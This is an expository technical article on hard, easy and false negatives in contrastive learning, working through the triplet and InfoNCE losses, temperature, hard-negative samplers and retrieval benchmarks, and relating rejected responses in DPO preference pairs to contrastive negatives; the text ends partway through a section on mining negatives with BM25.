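# Hard Negatives in Contrastive Learning and What They Teach About Preference Optimization

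## Background: contrastive training, negatives and preference pairs

A hard negative is a training example that a model should tell apart from the right answer but currently scores as similar to it. The term comes from contrastive learning, a family of methods that train a neural network to score something that matches a given item higher than something that does not. Engineers build face recognition and text search this way. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method published in 2023, similarly trains language models on the contrast between an answer that a human rater preferred and one that the rater rejected.

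### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network called an encoder computes from an input such as a photograph or a paragraph. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) represented a face with 128 numbers, and *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) used 768 for a question or a passage of text. Older search engines also turned texts into vectors, but each entry stood for one word in the vocabulary. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* that the entries of an embedding can't be interpreted individually in this way. They have meaning only through the vector's position relative to other vectors.

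The usual measure of that relative position is cosine similarity. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

$$s(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. The ratio is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

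Many systems first scale every embedding to length 1. Cosine similarity then equals the dot product, and the squared distance between two embeddings equals $2 - 2s(u,v)$, so a smaller distance always means a higher similarity. Other systems, such as Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, use the dot product without scaling.

In search, this arrangement lets an engineer encode a whole collection in advance, as Karpukhin and colleagues did with 21 million Wikipedia passages. When a query arrives, the system computes only the query's vector and looks up its nearest neighbours.

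### Anchors, positives and negatives

Contrastive training teaches an encoder to place matching items close together. Each training example has an anchor (the item to match), a positive (an item that should match it) and one or more negatives (items that should not). Training pulls the positive's embedding towards the anchor's and pushes the negatives' embeddings away from it.

With images, the positive can come from the same photo as the anchor. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) took two random crops of each photo, resized them, distorted their colours and blurred them. One crop serves as the anchor and the other as its positive, while crops of other photos serve as negatives, so the photos need no labels. The colour distortion is important because crops of one photo tend to share their colours, and a network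 could otherwise match them on colour alone.

In text retrieval, the anchor is a query and the positive is a passage that answers it. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The answer is in a passage that says the actor Sala Baker is best known for playing the villain Sauron. A keyword search has trouble finding this passage because it doesn't contain the words "bad guy". A trained encoder can retrieve the passage by placing "bad guy" near "villain".

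### The triplet loss

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from what the trainer wants, and training consists of lowering it. Schroff and colleagues used the triplet loss, which for one anchor $x^a$, one positive $x^p$ and one negative $x^n$ is

$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\left(0,\; \|f(x^a)-f(x^p)\|^2 - \|f(x^a)-f(x^n)\|^2 + \alpha\right)$$

$f$ is the encoder, so $f(x^a)$ is the anchor's embedding, and the squared double bars denote the squared distance between two embeddings. The margin $\alpha$ is fixed at 0.2 in the paper's face-recognition system. The loss is zero when the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least $\alpha$.

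Suppose the positive lies at a squared distance of 0.5. A negative at 0.6 is only 0.1 farther away, which is less than the margin, and the loss is 0.1. A negative at 0.9 clears the margin, so the loss is zero and training on the triplet doesn't change the network. A collection of face photos contains a vast number of triplets, and many of them have zero loss, which is why researchers began to study how to choose negatives.

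### The InfoNCE loss

The triplet loss handles one negative at a time. InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced and named, sets a multiple-choice question instead: given the anchor, pick the positive out of a line-up. In the form now common, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) also uses, the loss for one anchor is

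$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{e^{s_0/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

Here $s_0$ is the cosine similarity between the anchor's embedding and the positive's, and $s_1$ to $s_K$ are the anchor's similarities to the $K$ negatives. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that divides every similarity score. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the positive's probability. Karpukhin and colleagues train their retriever with the same formula, but they use dot products as scores and no temperature, which is equivalent to $\tau = 1$.

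If a positive has similarity 0.8 and two negatives have similarities 0.6 and 0.1, then at $\tau = 1$ the positive receives a probability of 0.43 and the loss is 0.84. At $\tau = 0.1$, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The nearer negative counts about 1.6 times as much in the sum as the distant one at $\tau = 1$, and about 148 times as much at $\tau = 0.1$. Low temperatures therefore concentrate the loss on the hardest negatives. The next section explains how this affects training.

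Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that a perfectly trained model's exponentiated score would be proportional to the probability of the item given the anchor, divided by the probability of the item in general. A passage would therefore score highly if it is much more likely to accompany this query than to turn up at random. The derivation assumes that negatives are drawn at random from the whole collection, which is no longer true when a trainer deliberately selects hard ones.

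Random negatives are easy to get. Retrieval datasets typically list only the passages that match a query, so the trainer has to find the negatives. The simplest source is the training batch, the group of examples that the network processes in one step. With $B$ queries in a batch, each with its own positive passage, the trainer scores every query against every passage. The other queries' positives serve as each query's $B-1$ in-batch negatives, so no extra passages need encoding. Chen and colleagues do the same with crops of photos, and their largest batch, 8,192 photos, gives each positive pair 16,382 negatives.

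### Easy, hard and false negatives

Having many negatives does not by itself make them useful. A network can usually reject in-batch passages on topic alone, as *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) points out. For example, it needs little understanding to rule out a passage about *The Lord of the Rings* for a query about American history.

The table below shows a positive, an easy negative, a hard negative and a false negative for one query, "when was the united states pledge of allegiance adopted". The query comes from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that one of the passages supplied as a negative for this query also answers it. The positive and this false negative are from that paper. The easy negative is the Sala Baker passage from above, and the hard negative is the false negative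 without the sentence that gives the date.

| Passage | Does it answer the query? | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Congress formally adopted the pledge in 1942 | Yes | Positive |
| Sala Baker played the villain Sauron | No, and the topic is different | Easy negative |
| Louis Albert Bowman first suggested adding "under God" to the pledge | No, though the topic is the same | Hard negative |
| Congress first officially recognised the pledge on June 22, 1942; Bowman suggested "under God" | Yes | False negative |

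An easy negative is one that the current model already scores far below the positive. A hard negative scores close to the positive, or above it. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, describe the informative cases as pairs that the encoder maps close together but that should be far apart. Some retrieval researchers use "hard" more loosely, for any unlabelled passage that resembles the query in wording or meaning. Under the stricter definition, hardness depends on the model as well as the passage. The Bowman sentence may be hard early in training and easy by the end, once the encoder has learned to look for a date of adoption.

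A false negative is a valid match used as a negative. The error is in the label, so training the encoder better does not remove it. False negatives are common because the people who build a dataset cannot read the whole collection for every query. For MS MARCO, a widely used set of web searches, assessors looked at a few passages per query and marked the relevant ones (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*). Trainers then treat every other passage as a non-match.

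The hard negative and the false negative in the table differ by a single sentence, and an encoder will probably place both near the query. Mining for high-scoring negatives will therefore return a mix of the two kinds.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Language models that answer questions learn from similarly structured data. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). In the standard method, the model writes two responses and a person or another model picks the better one. Pairs can also come from an existing dataset produced by another model or writer.

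*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses about the smallest preference pair possible. The prompt contains a statement, and the model must reply in one word whether it agrees. "No" is the chosen response and "Never" is the rejected one.

To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about how they come about. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

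$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_w))}{\exp(r(x,y_w))+\exp(r(x,y_l))} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a coin toss. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to the rewards of both responses changes nothing.

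### From rewards to the DPO loss

Before DPO, trainers usually fitted a separate reward model to the preference data, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's answers. The language model in training is called the policy, $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy near a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd text on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

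Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies up the responses with high reward. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

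$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Now the Bradley-Terry model helps, because it needs only the difference between two rewards. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses and cancels. What is left contains only probabilities that the two language models can supply. Putting the policy in training in the place of $\pi^*$, Rafailov and colleagues obtained the DPO loss for one pair:

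$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l\big), \qquad \hat r_w = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The term $\hat r_l$ is the same expression with the rejected response $y_l$ in place of $y_w$. Both terms are called implicit rewards. Since a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, each equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The implicit reward is positive if the response has become more likely since the start of training and negative if it has become less likely.

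As a made-up example for the one-word pair, suppose the reference model gives "No" a probability of 0.50 and "Never" 0.10, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Later in training, the policy gives "No" 0.60 and "Never" 0.05. The implicit rewards are now about 0.018 and −0.069, their difference is about 0.087, and the loss has dropped to 0.650.

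### Is a rejected response a negative?

A preference pair resembles a small contrastive training example, with the prompt as the anchor, the chosen response as the positive and the rejected response as the negative. The formulas are also similar, and a later section compares the two losses. If the chosen response is "No", a rejected "Never" would be a hard negative because it means almost the same. A rejected response that is just as good as the chosen one would be a false negative. Some methods already apply this analogy by deliberately selecting harder rejected responses.

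Contrastive learning and preference optimization differ in ways that call for care when comparing them. A passage about Sauron, used as a negative for a question about the pledge, does not answer the question, whereas a rejected response may be a good answer that a rater liked a little less. DPO contrasts the chosen response with one alternative, while InfoNCE may use thousands of negatives. Training an encoder changes the vectors it produces, whereas DPO changes the probabilities with which a model generates text.

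Research on images and retrieval has produced findings on when hard negatives help, how often they are mislabelled, and when they make training fail. Some of these findings may follow from the shape of the loss, in which case they should also hold for rejected responses. Others may depend on how embeddings are trained, so anyone who relies on the analogy to build preference data needs to know which findings apply.

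## Why hard negatives help: how the loss weights them

The triplet loss is zero for any negative that is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin. InfoNCE has no such cut-off, because every negative adds a term to the sum in its denominator. The gradient of the loss gives exactly how much each negative contributes to training.

### The gradient of InfoNCE

The derivative of the loss with respect to a similarity score is the rate at which the loss changes as that score changes. Scores with larger derivatives have more influence on how training adjusts the network.

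Taking the logarithm of the fraction splits the InfoNCE loss into two terms:

$$L = -\frac{s_0}{\tau} + \log\left(e^{s_0/\tau} + e^{s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_K/\tau}\right)$$

The first term contains only the positive's score, and its derivative with respect to $s_0$ is $-1/\tau$. The derivative of the second term with respect to any score $s_j$ is $P_j/\tau$, where $P_j$ is the softmax probability of item $j$, that is, $e^{s_j/\tau}$ divided by the whole sum. Together they give

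$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \frac{P_j}{\tau} \;\text{ for each negative } j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_0} = -\frac{1-P_0}{\tau}$$

A negative's derivative is above zero, so training lowers its similarity to the anchor. The positive's derivative is below zero, so training raises its similarity. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, point out that the pull on the positive is exactly as strong as the pushes on all the negatives together, because the probabilities add up to one. Dividing one negative's push by this total gives its share:

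$$r_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

This is a softmax over the negatives alone. The positive's score affects the size of the total push but not each negative's share of it. For three negatives with similarities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the shares are as follows.

| Negative's similarity to the anchor | Share at τ = 0.1 | Share at τ = 0.5 | Share at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
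| 0.9 | 98% | 61% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 27% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 12% | 21% |

Hard negatives also determine how much the network can learn from a batch. If the positive has a similarity of 0.95 and τ is 0.1, the pull on it is 3.8 with all three negatives in the batch. Removing the negative at 0.9 reduces the pull to 0.11, about one thirty-fourth as much. A random batch without hard negatives therefore changes the network very little, which is the basic argument for seeking them out.

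The network can change a similarity score only by moving embeddings, and an embedding of fixed length can only rotate. A negative therefore acts on the anchor only through the part of its vector at right angles to the anchor's, which has length $\sqrt{1-s^2}$. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Effectiveness of Sampled Softmax Loss for Item Recommendation* that the push on the anchor's embedding is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{1-s^2}\,e^{s/\tau}$. (Their anchor is a user, and their candidates are products or films.) In the example at τ = 0.5, the negative at 0.9 has 2.2 times the share of the one at 0.5, but it pushes the embedding only 1.1 times as hard.

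This push is strongest at a similarity of $s = (\sqrt{\tau^2+4}-\tau)/2$, which is about 0.95 when τ is 0.1, and it falls to zero at a similarity of 1. Wu and colleagues consider this drop an advantage, since a nearly identical "negative" may really be a match. But the drop offers much protection only at similarities very close to 1. At τ = 0.1, a negative with a similarity of 0.99 still pushes about two-thirds as hard as one at the peak.

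### Temperature as a hardness control

*Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) notes that the original 2018 version of InfoNCE had no temperature. Later researchers added one. Common values now lie between 0.01 and 1, according to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026). CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, learns its temperature during training, starting at 0.07 and ending at 0.01.

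Wang and Liu worked out what happens at the extremes. As τ approaches zero, the loss approaches

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\max\left(s_{\max} - s_0,\; 0\right)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the similarity of the nearest negative. This is a triplet loss with no margin, and it ignores every negative except the hardest. As τ grows very large, the loss instead gives all negatives the same weight.

Networks trained with the first extreme learned nothing useful. To test the second extreme and the range in between, Wang and Liu trained encoders on four image collections without labels. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photos in 10 and 100 classes, SVHN contains images of house numbers, and ImageNet100 contains larger photos in 100 classes.

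| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, τ = 0.07 | 79.75 | 51.82 | 92.55 | 71.53 |
| InfoNCE, τ = 0.3 | 83.27 | 56.44 | 95.47 | 75.10 |
| InfoNCE, τ = 0.7 | 82.69 | 50.99 | 94.17 | 69.03 |
| InfoNCE, τ = 1 | 82.21 | 48.33 | 92.07 | 63.57 |
| Equal weights, all negatives | 74.83 | 39.31 | 70.83 | 48.09 |
| Equal weights, nearest 4,095 negatives only | 84.84 | 55.71 | 94.99 | 74.31 |

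Equal weighting scores between 8 and 27 percentage points lower than τ = 0.3. In the last row, the loss still treats its negatives equally, but training uses only the 4,095 nearest to the anchor. This beats InfoNCE on CIFAR-10 and comes within a percentage point of it on the other three datasets. Training has to concentrate on hard negatives, but it seems to matter little whether it does so through the softmax or through the selection of examples.

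### Spreading embeddings out or keeping similar items together

Accuracy in the table peaks at an intermediate temperature. Wang and Liu explain this as a compromise between uniformity and tolerance. Uniformity measures how evenly the embeddings spread over the sphere of possible directions, and an even spread makes items easier to tell apart. Tolerance is the average similarity between items of the same class. On CIFAR-10, raising τ from 0.07 to 1 lowered their uniformity score from 3.86 to 2.96 and raised tolerance from 0.04 to 0.37.

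The two conflict because the loss doesn't use class labels. It treats every other photo as a negative, including photos of the same kind of thing. A picture of a dog will have other dogs among its nearest negatives, and a low temperature directs most of the push at those nearest negatives. Wang and Liu add that swapping the positions of two photos, along with their crops, doesn't change the loss. An arrangement that groups dogs together can therefore score the same as one that scatters them.

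High tolerance does not guarantee good embeddings. An encoder that maps every input to the same point has the highest possible tolerance but is useless. On CIFAR-10, the loss that weights all negatives equally produced the highest tolerance in the comparison, 0.61, and the lowest accuracy.

Explicitly selecting hard negatives eases the conflict. When Wang and Liu applied InfoNCE to only the nearest negatives, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.19% at both τ = 0.7 and τ = 1, higher than the best result for ordinary InfoNCE. With the selection already favouring hard negatives, the embeddings no longer crowded together at high temperatures.

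Other researchers let the temperature vary. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) replaces the fixed temperature with an adaptive one, for the reason Wang and Liu gave. *TeMo* (2026), a method for matching images and text, sets a separate temperature for each anchor-candidate pair according to the pair's similarity. *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (2025) changes the effective temperature by adding a term to InfoNCE that pulls positives closer. It shows that this term acts like a lower temperature in the denominator when the model is uncertain.

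### Robinson and colleagues' sampler

Temperature affects the positive and the negatives together. In 2020, Robinson and colleagues proposed a separate control for the negatives. They wanted negatives that come from a different class than the anchor and that the encoder currently places near it. For the second aim they defined a new distribution over negatives:

$$q_\kappa(x^-) \propto e^{\kappa f(x)\cdot f(x^-)}\; p(x^-)$$

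Here $p$ is the distribution from which ordinary training draws random negatives, and $f(x)\cdot f(x^-)$ is the dot product of the anchor's and the negative's embeddings. The hardness parameter κ, which the paper writes as β, sets how strongly the sampler favours items similar to the anchor. At κ = 0, the sampler draws at random. Robinson and colleagues build the temperature into the length of the embeddings, so the dot product takes the place of $s/\tau$ in the formulas above.

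Drawing from $q_\kappa$ directly would mean changing how the trainer assembles batches, and the distribution shifts whenever the encoder changes. Robinson and colleagues used importance weighting instead. The trainer draws negatives at random as usual, then counts each one more or less heavily, depending on how much more or less often $q_\kappa$ would have drawn it. For the negatives' term in the loss, this gives

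$$\mathbb{E}_{x^-\sim q_\kappa}\!\left[e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)}\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x^-\sim p}\!\left[e^{(\kappa+1)\, f(x)\cdot f(x^-)}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{x^-\sim p}\!\left[e^{\kappa f(x)\cdot f(x^-)}\right]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over draws. The trainer can estimate both averages on the right from the batch, since the loss already needs all the dot products. In code, each negative's term in the InfoNCE sum gets the weight

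$$w_j = \frac{e^{\kappa s_j/\tau}}{\frac{1}{K}\left(e^{\kappa s_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{\kappa s_K/\tau}\right)}$$

The weights average 1. For the three negatives above, with τ = 0.5 and κ = 1, they are 1.82, 0.82 and 0.37. They raise the hardest negative's share of the sum from 61% to 80% and lower the others' shares from 27% to 16% and from 12% to 3%. A softmax at temperature $\tau/(\kappa+1)$, here 0.25, would produce the same shares. Lowering the temperature would also change the positive's term, which the weights leave unchanged.

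The first aim, that negatives come from a different class than the anchor, is harder to meet because the data have no labels. Robinson and colleagues subtract an estimate of what false negatives contribute. A later section explains this correction.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix matches this formula only at κ = 1, because it multiplies the weights by κ, whereas the formula has κ in the exponent. In code copied from the appendix, a larger κ therefore increases the weight of all negatives by the same factor, without favouring the hard ones.

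### The worst-case limit and the packing theorem

As κ grows, the sampler concentrates on the items of other classes that are most similar to the anchor. Robinson and colleagues prove that the loss then approaches the highest value that any choice of true negatives could give for a given encoder. Training becomes a two-player game in which one player picks the negatives that maximize the loss and the other picks the encoder that minimizes this maximum.

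Their theorem describes the best encoder in this game when the number of negatives is unlimited. It maps all items of a class to a single point. If the classes are equally large, the points $v_c$ solve

$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_C}\; \sum_{c} \min_{c'\neq c} \|v_c - v_{c'}\|^2$$

The average squared distance from each class to its nearest neighbour is as large as possible. This is a version of the old geometry problem of fitting a fixed number of balls on a sphere while making them as large as possible. Three classes on a circle end up 120 degrees apart, and four classes in three dimensions form a tetrahedron.

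Wide gaps are useful because an embedding can be some distance from its class's point and still be closer to it than to any other. Robinson and colleagues also prove that a near-optimal encoder allows accurate classification by nearest point, with an error rate that shrinks in proportion to the excess loss. The proofs require every negative to come from another class, which unsupervised training cannot ensure.

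### Gains on images, graphs and text

For images, Robinson and colleagues added their weights to Chen and colleagues' two-crop method. With 510 negatives per anchor, accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on STL10, a collection of mostly unlabelled photos, and by 3 points on CIFAR-100. Part of this came from the correction for false negatives, as the gains over a baseline that already had it were 3.2 and 1.9 points. On tinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy was 53.4% with the original method, 53.7% with the correction alone and 57.0% with the full sampler.

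Results on CIFAR-10 improved only slightly, and the gain disappeared as the number of negatives grew. With another training method, which keeps 65,536 negatives in memory, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.08% to 88.47%.

The second test used graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. The sampler beat the existing method on six of the eight datasets and matched it on the other two. The largest gain was 3.2 points, on a set of enzymes. The sampler did at least as well as the existing method in 17 of the 24 combinations of dataset and κ that the team tried.

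The results for text were weaker. Robinson and colleagues trained sentence embeddings with neighbouring sentences as positives and evaluated them on six classification tasks. They report that the sampler equalled or beat the baseline on five, but they count the better result from κ = 1 and κ = 2 for each task. On paraphrase recognition, accuracy was 73.6% for the baseline, 73.9% at κ = 1 and 73.5% at κ = 2. On question classification, it fell from 89.8% for the baseline to 89.2% at κ = 1 and 88.7% at κ = 2. The evidence that this sampler helps is therefore mostly from images and graphs.

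It also shortened training. At κ = 1, the encoder needed 60 passes through STL10 and 125 through CIFAR-100 to reach the accuracy that the ordinary method reached in 400.

On images, accuracy rose with κ at first and then fell. To test whether false negatives caused the fall, Robinson and colleagues used class labels to choose the positives, which also makes the correction for false negatives accurate. Accuracy then kept rising with κ until it levelled off. This suggests that uncorrected false negatives, rather than hardness itself, reduce accuracy at high κ. Gradually lowering κ to zero during training made the result less sensitive to the starting value.

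Dong, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Hard Negative Samples for Contrastive Learning*, later reran the sampler with a smaller network and half as many passes through the data. The sampler raised accuracy from 82.35% to 85.91% on CIFAR-10, from 52.02% to 58.71% on CIFAR-100 and from 25.22% to 37.15% on tinyImageNet. These gains are larger than the original ones, perhaps partly because training was shorter and a method that learns faster has a bigger lead early on. The sampler improved accuracy in both studies, but the size of the gain clearly depends on the set-up.

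### Synthetic negatives made by mixing

If a batch contains too few hard negatives, a trainer can manufacture some. Dong and colleagues take the 32 negatives nearest to the anchor, pick two at random and mix their embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$:

$$h = \alpha z_i + (1-\alpha) z_j, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Mixing the embeddings of existing negatives in pairs gives eight new negatives for each anchor. A mixture corresponds to no real image and needs no extra pass through the encoder. Under cosine similarity, it can be harder than either of the negatives it combines. For example, if two negatives each have similarity 0.7 to the anchor and 0.5 to each other, their midpoint has similarity 0.81 to the anchor.

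The full method combines mixing with Robinson and colleagues' weights and false-negative correction. Dong and colleagues also tested the parts separately (accuracy in percent).

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | tinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' method | 82.35 | 52.02 | 25.22 |
| With mixing only | 82.55 | 51.88 | 25.28 |
| With mixing and false-negative correction | 84.78 | 53.24 | 26.16 |
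| With Robinson and colleagues' sampler | 85.91 | 58.71 | 37.15 |
| With all of these | 86.20 | 60.01 | 37.31 |

Mixing alone changed accuracy by 0.2 points or less, which may be noise. Adding mixing to the sampler raised accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.3 or less elsewhere. Most of the improvement came from giving more weight to the hard negatives already in the batch.

An earlier mixing method, MoCHi, did better in the same experiments. It reached 51.49% on CIFAR-100, compared with 47.71% for MoCo v2, which it extends. MoCHi mixes negatives with the anchor as well as with one another, and mixing with the anchor usually places the result closer to it.

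### Do hard negatives change the optimum?

*Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) shows that when labels are available, training has the same target with hard negatives as with ordinary ones, although the packing theorem could suggest that hard negatives help by providing a better target. The result holds for any number of negatives and any hardness. Jiang and colleagues object that Robinson and colleagues' analysis covers only the limit of infinitely many negatives and infinite hardness.

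The proof assumes $C$ equally common classes, embeddings of length at most 1 with at least $C-1$ dimensions, and negatives drawn only from other classes. For any encoder, the loss with hard negatives is at least as high as the loss with ordinary ones, because the sampler draws high-similarity negatives more often and these increase the loss more. The ordinary loss is lowest when each class occupies a single point and every two classes have similarity $-1/(C-1)$. In that arrangement, all negatives are equally similar to the anchor, so the sampler draws them all with equal probability and the two losses are equal. The arrangement is therefore also the optimum for the loss with hard negatives.

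Wide, equal gaps between classes are evidently not unique to hard negatives, since recent work extends this finding to other losses. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) proves that encoders near the optimum are also near this equal spacing. *Multi-Marginal Inverse Optimal Transport for Contrastive Learning Via Explicit Anchor-Positive-Negative Coupling* (2026) finds the same arrangement among the optima of a quite different contrastive objective.

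In practice, training may not reach the optimum without hard negatives. Jiang and colleagues calculated that the lowest possible loss on CIFAR-100 in their set-up was 0.3105. After 400 passes through the data, training with ordinary negatives reached 0.3384, while training with hard negatives reached 0.3106 at κ = 5 and 0.3107 at κ = 10. The loss was higher at κ = 2 (0.3603) and κ = 30 (0.3222). Without hard negatives, the class averages used only some of the available dimensions, a form of the collapse that a later section covers.

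Classification accuracy at κ = 5 and κ = 10 was more than 40 points higher than with ordinary negatives. This gain is not directly comparable to the gains of 3 to 7 points above, because Jiang and colleagues used no distorted crops in this experiment and used labels to draw positives from the anchor's class. Their ordinary loss also had a temperature of 1, which only mildly favors hard negatives. By the formula given earlier, κ = 5 at τ = 1 divides the weight among negatives roughly as a temperature of 0.17 would, which is close to the range of 0.2 to 0.3 where Wang and Liu found the best accuracy without any sampler. Much of the 40-point gain may therefore reflect a poor baseline temperature.

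The equivalence also fails when the negatives are unlabelled. Some then come from the anchor's own class, and the sampler picks these more often because they are the most similar to the anchor. Jiang and colleagues could not determine the optimum in this case. On an artificial dataset with three classes, hard negatives did not help when the negatives were labelled, and distorted the arrangement of the classes when they were not. On CIFAR-100, κ = 5, 10 and 30 all brought the classes close to equal spacing with labels, but without labels κ = 5 was the best of the values they tried.

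Hard negatives may also affect more than training speed. Jiang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the encoder can separate the classes perfectly and has enough dimensions to space them equally. A search engine with millions of passages and 768 dimensions doesn't have enough dimensions for this, and it will rank some passages in the wrong order however it is trained. The choice of negatives can then affect which errors remain.

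*On the Theories Behind Hard Negative Sampling for Recommendation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies a pairwise loss, $-\log\sigma$ of the positive's score minus the negative's, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss behind DPO. With random negatives, minimising this loss approximately maximises the proportion of positive-negative pairs that the model ranks correctly. That measure gives equal weight to errors at the top and the bottom of a list.

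The rankings P N N P N N and N P P N N N each contain two positives (P) and four negatives (N). Both put six of the eight positive-negative pairs in the right order, but only the first has a positive at the top. If we count only pairs that include the highest-ranked negative, the first ranking gets one of two right and the second gets none. Shi and colleagues prove that drawing negatives only from the top $M$ of the current ranking is equivalent to optimising this restricted measure, with $M$ setting how many negatives count. Softmax-based sampling, which uses a temperature to control the negatives' hardness, optimises a smoothed version of the measure.

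In experiments on three recommendation datasets, hard sampling beat a method that computes the gradient over all the negatives. Faster learning alone would not explain this, since a method that uses all the data should eventually reach at least as good an optimum of the ordinary loss. In a simulation of 100,000 random rankings, the restricted measure, with the best choice of $M$, had a correlation above 0.8 with most measures of the quality of the top results, while the unrestricted measure's correlations stayed below 0.4.

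Shi and colleagues conclude that the hardness of negatives should be adjusted to the number of results the user will see. A model that will show five recommendations should be trained with harder negatives than one that will show fifty.

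## Finding hard negatives for text retrieval and keeping them current

In text retrieval, almost every random batch lacks hard negatives and therefore produces very little gradient. MS MARCO contains 8.8 million passages. If 100 of them are hard for a given query, 127 randomly drawn passages will include one of the 100 for only about one query in 700. *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) describes how the similarity of an unrelated passage soon drops to a very low value, after which the passage contributes almost nothing to training. Random batches also do little to train the model to distinguish a relevant passage from one that is merely on the same topic.

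Trainers therefore look elsewhere for harder negatives, using keyword search, an already trained dense retriever, or the retriever they are training.

### In-batch negatives and keyword search

Keyword search is the simplest source of hard negatives. The standard formula, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. Karpukhin and colleagues took passages that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer, and compared them with other negatives on Natural Questions. The table gives the percentage of development questions for which the top 5, 20 or 100 retrieved passages contained the answer.

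| Negatives for each question | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 random passages | 47.0 | 64.3 | 77.8 |
| 7 BM25 passages | 50.0 | 63.3 | 74.8 |
| 7 in-batch | 51.1 | 69.1 | 80.8 |
| 31 in-batch | 52.1 | 70.8 | 82.1 |
| 127 in-batch | 55.8 | 73.0 | 83.1 |
| 31 in-batch and 32 BM25 (one per question) | 65.0 | 77.3 | 84.4 |
| 31 in-batch and 64 BM25 (two per question) | 64.5 | 76.4 | 84.0 |
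| 127 in-batch and 128 BM25 (one per question) | 65.8 | 78.0 | 84.9 |

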